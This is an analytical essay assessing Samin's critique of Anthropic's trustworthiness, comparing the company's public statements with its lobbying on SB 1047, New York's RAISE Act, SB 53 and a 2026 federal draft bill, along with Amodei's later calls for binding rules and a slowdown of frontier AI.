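Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, made the most detailed criticism of Samin's reasoning. He agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that collecting them was useful. But he thought the post aimed to lower trust in Anthropic more than to work out what was going on there. He advised reading it as a compilation of links and discarding most of the story around them.

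Ngo's main complaints were that "untrustworthy" meant little without a standard of comparison, such as other AI labs, companies in general or people in general, and that it was hard to separate what Samin knew from what he had inferred. When Samin asked for examples, Ngo gave six, including the claims that Anthropic's better conduct is "fully explained by having to maintain a good image internally" and that Anthropic is now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that the two companies might divide their staff, computing power and executives' time very differently, and he could not tell whether Samin knew anything about this.

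Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with the founders of Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company that OpenAI had funded and Samin had criticised. The shares give him no obvious reason to defend Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but the friendship might have made him less patient with Samin.

Samin answered that a conclusion can be true without being nuanced, and that "untrustworthy" can fairly describe a system with many parts. He said he had deliberately added argument to the facts because employees who had heard a good explanation for each incident might never ask how likely all the incidents were together. Ngo replied that calling a company untrustworthy, like calling a person unreliable, hides a question of degree. Months earlier, a commenter on Samin's draft had advised him to have "less of a thesis" and simply document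 what Anthropic had done.

Ngo is only partly right that Samin sets no standard. Samin's standard is an idealised Anthropic, but he does not say how far short of it a company must fall before it stops deserving trust. Ngo's complaint about Samin's inferences is stronger, and Samin's discussion of the EU code supports it. He gives a warning about a plan in one section, then presents the plan as carried out in the conclusion.

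Another commenter thought it was a mistake to talk about trusting a company at all, because Anthropic consists of executives, staff, directors, investors and others who influence different decisions. This commenter did not defend the leadership, and thought most of the staff believed what the leaders said too readily. The commenter worried more that the leaders feared misaligned AI too little and would keep building stronger models when the evidence was ambiguous, a problem that honesty would not fix. A reply held that companies do make decisions, and that outsiders can reasonably ask whether a company will do what it promises even if they trust many of the people in it. The first commenter largely agreed. Samin's readers can ask whether Anthropic will do what it promises, since that question concerns predictable behaviour and does not require a company to have a character.

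Some commenters traced the whole dispute to different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is low, Anthropic may have done a lot of good by showing that a leading model can also be relatively safe, but if it is high, the company has sped up a race that ought to stop. Those estimates explain much of the disagreement about whether people should work at Anthropic. They explain less of the dispute over its lobbying, because a lobbyist who told officials one thing and the public another would have misled somebody whatever the risk.

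### Drift, deception and changes in one direction

One commenter found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were conspiring to deceive their staff, partly because the company employs many people of the kind who quit OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought it more likely that well-meaning leaders had biased beliefs, reported events selectively without feeling deceptive, or failed to supervise less committed colleagues. Samin replied that this list was closer to his own view than a choice between faithful and deceptive leaders. That is a significant concession from someone who also accuses Clark of lying in public, because his general case no longer depends on a conspiracy.

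Samin thinks Anthropic weakened state AI rules out of self-interest, while David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought it promoted them for the same reason. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* quotes Sacks accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a frenzy of state regulation. Commercial interest can explain almost any position a company takes, so it is weak evidence for either account.

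Samin's best argument about motive is that the views of Anthropic's leaders have consistently moved towards a less responsible Anthropic. If they were honestly learning, he writes, their views should have moved like a random walk, sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company changes its position six times, and honest learning is equally likely to move it towards laxity or strictness each time. All six changes would then be towards laxity one time in 64. If commercial pressure made each change towards laxity 90 per cent likely, all six would go that way about 53 per cent of the time. The pattern would therefore be about 34 times as likely under commercial pressure as under honest learning. A seventh change, towards strictness, would reduce that ratio to about 7.

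The calculation assumes that the changes are independent, and they probably were not. People who learn honestly cannot predict which way they will next change their minds, but a single lesson can shift many of their positions together. Leaders who became convinced that rivals would never slow down, for example, might honestly abandon a policy of staying behind the frontier, drop a plan to pause and resist rules that they expected to bind only some companies. Those three changes would then provide roughly as much evidence of pressure as one.

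Samin also chose which changes to count, and he left out Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, announced less than three months before his post. He could fairly reply that endorsing SB 53 was not a move towards strictness, because it was a weaker law than SB 1047. But Anthropic had gone from a favourable letter without an endorsement to a formal endorsement of binding rules, and a test of direction should include that. The argument works better for the weakened RSP commitments, which all reduced Anthropic's own obligations. Even there, it is evidence that pressure shaped the leaders' decisions, but not of whether they knew this or had persuaded themselves that the changes were justified.

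## Anthropic's public positions after SB 1047

Outsiders can test part of Samin's account without knowing who his sources are. If he is right that Anthropic wants credit for supporting regulation but doesn't want strong rules, we would expect it either to ask openly for light rules, or to call for strong ones and then propose weaker ones when it has to draft a bill. In 2025 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. In 2026 it called for binding safety tests and government power to block dangerous models, but the bill it gave to congressional offices was much weaker.

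### The op-ed against a moratorium

In June 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US Senate was considering. In a New York Times op-ed, quoted at length in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would stop states from acting while Congress had no plan of its own. He proposed instead a federal standard that would require developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to disclose what they did to make the models safe. He said state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and that a national standard could later supersede them.

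Samin thinks this wording excludes the mandatory audits that Amodei had recommended to senators in 2023, any duty on companies to follow their own RSPs, and even SB 1047 with all of Anthropic's amendments. He has a good case on audits, which are not among the proposals The Hill describes, and on SB 1047, because Anthropic's version would have gone beyond transparency by making the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in liability. He is less convincing about RSPs. A company that must truthfully disclose how it tests its models cannot safely ignore its published policy, and three months later Anthropic endorsed a bill that penalised companies for breaking their published commitments.

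Amodei left open the possibility of further regulation, writing that transparency would help lawmakers "decide whether further government action is needed". But Anthropic firmly opposed going further at the time. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reports that the company proposed a transparency framework in July and argued that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

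In the op-ed, Amodei opposed a moratorium on state laws when OpenAI and Meta wanted Congress to override them. But he also accepted that a federal law limited to transparency could replace state laws, including stronger ones. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* criticised him for this, arguing that a mandate like his could undermine state efforts to prohibit abusive uses of AI. If Clark did privately ask Obernolte for preemption, as Samin alleges, he may have been asking for much the same thing that Amodei accepted in the op-ed.

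### Clark and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same month. Clark wrote on social media that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought that some definitions were unclear, that companies might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state enforced the law, and that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would produce needless reports. He added that the state could apparently impose multi-million dollar fines for minor, technical violations, and that "this represents a real risk to smaller companies".

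Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that much of this was "misleading and/or inflammatory". He said the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for final training runs, and that lobbyists were falsely describing it as a burden on startups. He also said courts typically reserved maximum fines for severe violations. Samin goes further and says Clark lied.

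The bill's definitions mostly support Bores. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) places its duties on a "large developer", which must have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A model ordinarily qualifies as a frontier model only if the computing power to train it costs more than $100 million, but a model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation qualifies at more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

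A startup that spends $6 million distilling one model has trained a frontier model, but it is not a large developer, because its spending is $94 million short of the required $100 million total. It would have to train 17 such models before the duties applied. The law firm Burgher Gray overlooks this requirement in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), which warns that a startup with $30 million in capital would have to comply after spending $5 million on distillation. That startup would still be far below the $100 million total.

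A small company could become a large developer by acquiring all the intellectual property rights to a frontier model from the company that trained it. This might happen if an AI company went bankrupt, but Clark described a different risk. He could also have meant companies merely smaller than Google, though few readers would have taken "smaller companies" to include a firm with $100 million to spend on training.

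Clark's remark about fines was also misleading. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but required the amount to reflect the "severity of the violation". His other objections had more substance. The bill gave companies no period to correct violations, and a reportable incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

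Clark's statement about smaller companies was therefore false in any ordinary sense. To call it a lie, Samin also has to show that Clark knew it was false. Samin says Clark would have known about the $100 million threshold, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's head of policy could have missed it after the company commented on the text. But Burgher Gray, a professional reader, got the distillation clause wrong, and Clark may have done the same. Clark was careless at best, and the episode fits Samin's wider complaint about how Anthropic talks about regulation, but it does not prove that Clark meant to deceive.

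### The EU code and SB 53

Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for advanced AI after the text was final. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused. Anthropic's signature is consistent with both sides of the dispute over its lobbying, since a company can sign a text it has tried to weaken.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September 2025 is more informative. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 and with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it.

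| | SB 1047, final version | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Standard the developer must meet | Reasonable care | No release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Its own published commitments |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
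| Penalties before harm | Only for an imminent risk | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter. Companies must publish a plan and follow it, the state does not set the plan's contents, and the reporting deadline is the one Anthropic wanted. But SB 53 lacks the liability rule that Anthropic's 2024 argument relied on. Anthropic therefore endorsed a weaker bill than the one it had offered to support a year earlier.

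Anthropic accepted broader whistleblower protection in SB 53 than it had sought in 2024, when it tried to limit protection to employees who reported false statements or breaches of their company's plan. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if their employer is following its plan. Anthropic wanted later laws to require more detail about testing and to let regulators update the rules.

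Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, which would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its competitors already followed. But OpenAI had similar practices and still opposed the bill. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore evidence against Samin's view that the company resists binding rules whenever it can, though not against his complaint that it resists strong ones.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, drew a similar distinction when he compared their lobbying that month. He rated Anthropic's recommendations as better for safety than those of other companies. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed preemption of state laws, while OpenAI and Meta supported preemption and Google wanted it alongside a light federal framework. But he also wrote that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency", and he suspected that AI companies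 were more hostile to regulation in private than in public. His assessment supports much of Samin's case about what Anthropic wanted in 2025, but not the claim that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047. He classed the company as neutral on the bill's final version.

### What became of the RAISE Act

SB 53 became the model for rewriting the RAISE Act. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, opened negotiations with a proposal that copied the California law almost word for word, according to City & State (2025), and legislative leaders then won back some stronger terms. Hochul signed the original bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it the next year.

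Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that the agreed changes cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The changes kept the 72-hour deadline that Clark had criticised and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to monitor AI development. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment also limits the term "large frontier developer" to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and omits the clause on distillation from its definition of a frontier model.

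Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, welcomed the result and said it should inspire Congress to build on the two states' laws. Ha attributes Hochul's changes to lobbying by the technology industry, but does not say whether Anthropic took part. Amodei later listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. That description is generous, because Clark had publicly criticised the bill just after it passed and Anthropic supported it once Hochul had obtained lower fines. Samin could reasonably cite this as another case of Anthropic supporting a bill only after others had weakened it.

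### The call for binding rules

Anthropic changed its position in June 2026. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

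The company also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. This condition was stricter than the one in the 2025 op-ed, which required only a transparency standard.

Samin had written seven months earlier that Amodei argued against any regulation except transparency requirements, but that was no longer true. The change also weakens Samin's argument that the views of Anthropic's leaders move only in a less responsible direction. Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and he asked for them 22 months later, which roughly matches that timeline.

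Amodei explained the delay by repeating the worry behind his SB 1047 letters, that a law written too early could impose useless work and miss the real dangers. He changed his mind partly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity.

This explanation is coherent, but it also partly supports the case for SB 1047. By Amodei's account, policymakers were now at least a year behind the technology. If Newsom had signed the bill, California would already have had a law covering some of these risks. Amodei had also recommended mandatory testing to the Senate in July 2023, before any of this evidence existed, so in 2026 he was partly returning to a position he had stopped pressing.

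### The draft bill for Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

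This power is much narrower than the one in Amodei's June essay, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. If evaluators found a 5 per cent chance that a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon within a year, the government could decide under the June proposal that this was too dangerous and block the model. Under the draft, it would first have to argue that a 5 per cent chance over a year was "imminent". The draft's list of dangers also omits automated AI research, one of the four areas in the essay. Even if evaluators' fees did not depend on a particular result, those with a reputation for leniency might get more work.

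Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, and would arguably make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. He thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns, and warned that the bill could end a promising moment for AI policy and prevent stronger rules later.

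Anthropic's explanations of the draft changed. A spokesperson first told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then said the draft put Anthropic's framework into legislative language for a few offices that had asked for this, and did not include everything the company wanted. He said some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become law.

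Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had followed SB 1047, was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argued that people read a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for, so if Anthropic offered this text as a starting point, it was presumably willing to accept something like it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that would have overridden some state laws, conceding that the wording was "not precise enough". The rewrite would answer the complaint about preemption but leave the narrow blocking power in place.

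The draft supports Samin better than anything else since 2024. His claims about private lobbying usually depend on people he cannot name, but here anyone can compare the private text with the public essay. The comparison shows that Anthropic asked for a weak power in private despite asking for a strong one in public, but it does not show why. Cimino's explanation is plausible if the offices wanted a modest bill that could pass, but a company that expected legislators to bargain its proposal down had good reason to start with a stronger one.

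### Whether Anthropic argues for a slowdown

Samin had asked Anthropic's staff why the company was consistently against regulation "that would slow everyone down". In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said progress since the summer had been extremely fast and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

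On 30 November, he turned this into proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, including testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Amodei wanted the law to set that wait at 60 to 90 days. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic would voluntarily begin with a 14-day wait and delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

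Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that runaway self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. The longer waits Amodei wants written into law would add about twelve to eighteen months, which is a real delay, though possibly still too short to solve the safety problems. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so Amodei has an honest reason to offer less than he wants the law to require of everyone.

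Other critics objected to the goal itself. Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

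Samin's question described Anthropic's public position reasonably well when he asked it in November 2025. A year later, Amodei was publicly asking for a law that would slow every frontier developer. Samin can still object that the slowdown is too small or that Anthropic may not fight for it in Congress, but he can no longer say that the company does not argue for a slowdown.

### Amodei's account of his own lobbying

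Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, made a related complaint in December. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI legislation, but people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered on 7 December with a long post about his work behind the scenes, which 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) describes in detail.

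Amodei said that Anthropic had spent money in 2025 and 2026 to counter Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict AI regulation. Ha had reported that this group, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to challenge Bores over the RAISE Act. Anthropic was therefore paying to oppose a group that was trying to unseat the legislator who had rebuked Clark. Amodei also said that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had helped Illinois pass the strongest law in the country. If the bills were as he described them, this is substantial evidence against Samin's critique. Legislators in those states could confirm the lobbying.

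Amodei was less convincing about the federal draft. He took responsibility for it and admitted that its preemption clause was too broad, but said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he thought the team had gone beyond its intended task. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the policies in the draft. It also leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's lobbyists ask for less than he does, which would matter to legislators whether or not he intended it.

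He also gave a new account of SB 1047. He said he had believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and all of them hated it. So he drafted several alternative versions, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, and wrote most of the July letter that Dempsey signed. He said he later called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position.

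If this is accurate, Anthropic's amendments were meant to save the bill, and Samin's point about the August letter's subject line matters much less, because the governor had heard from Amodei directly. But Amodei presumably repeated the letter's position, and the letter did not ask Newsom to sign. He was also defending his reputation two years later. Wiener and his staff would know whether the man who brought them alternative drafts was trying to get a bill passed.
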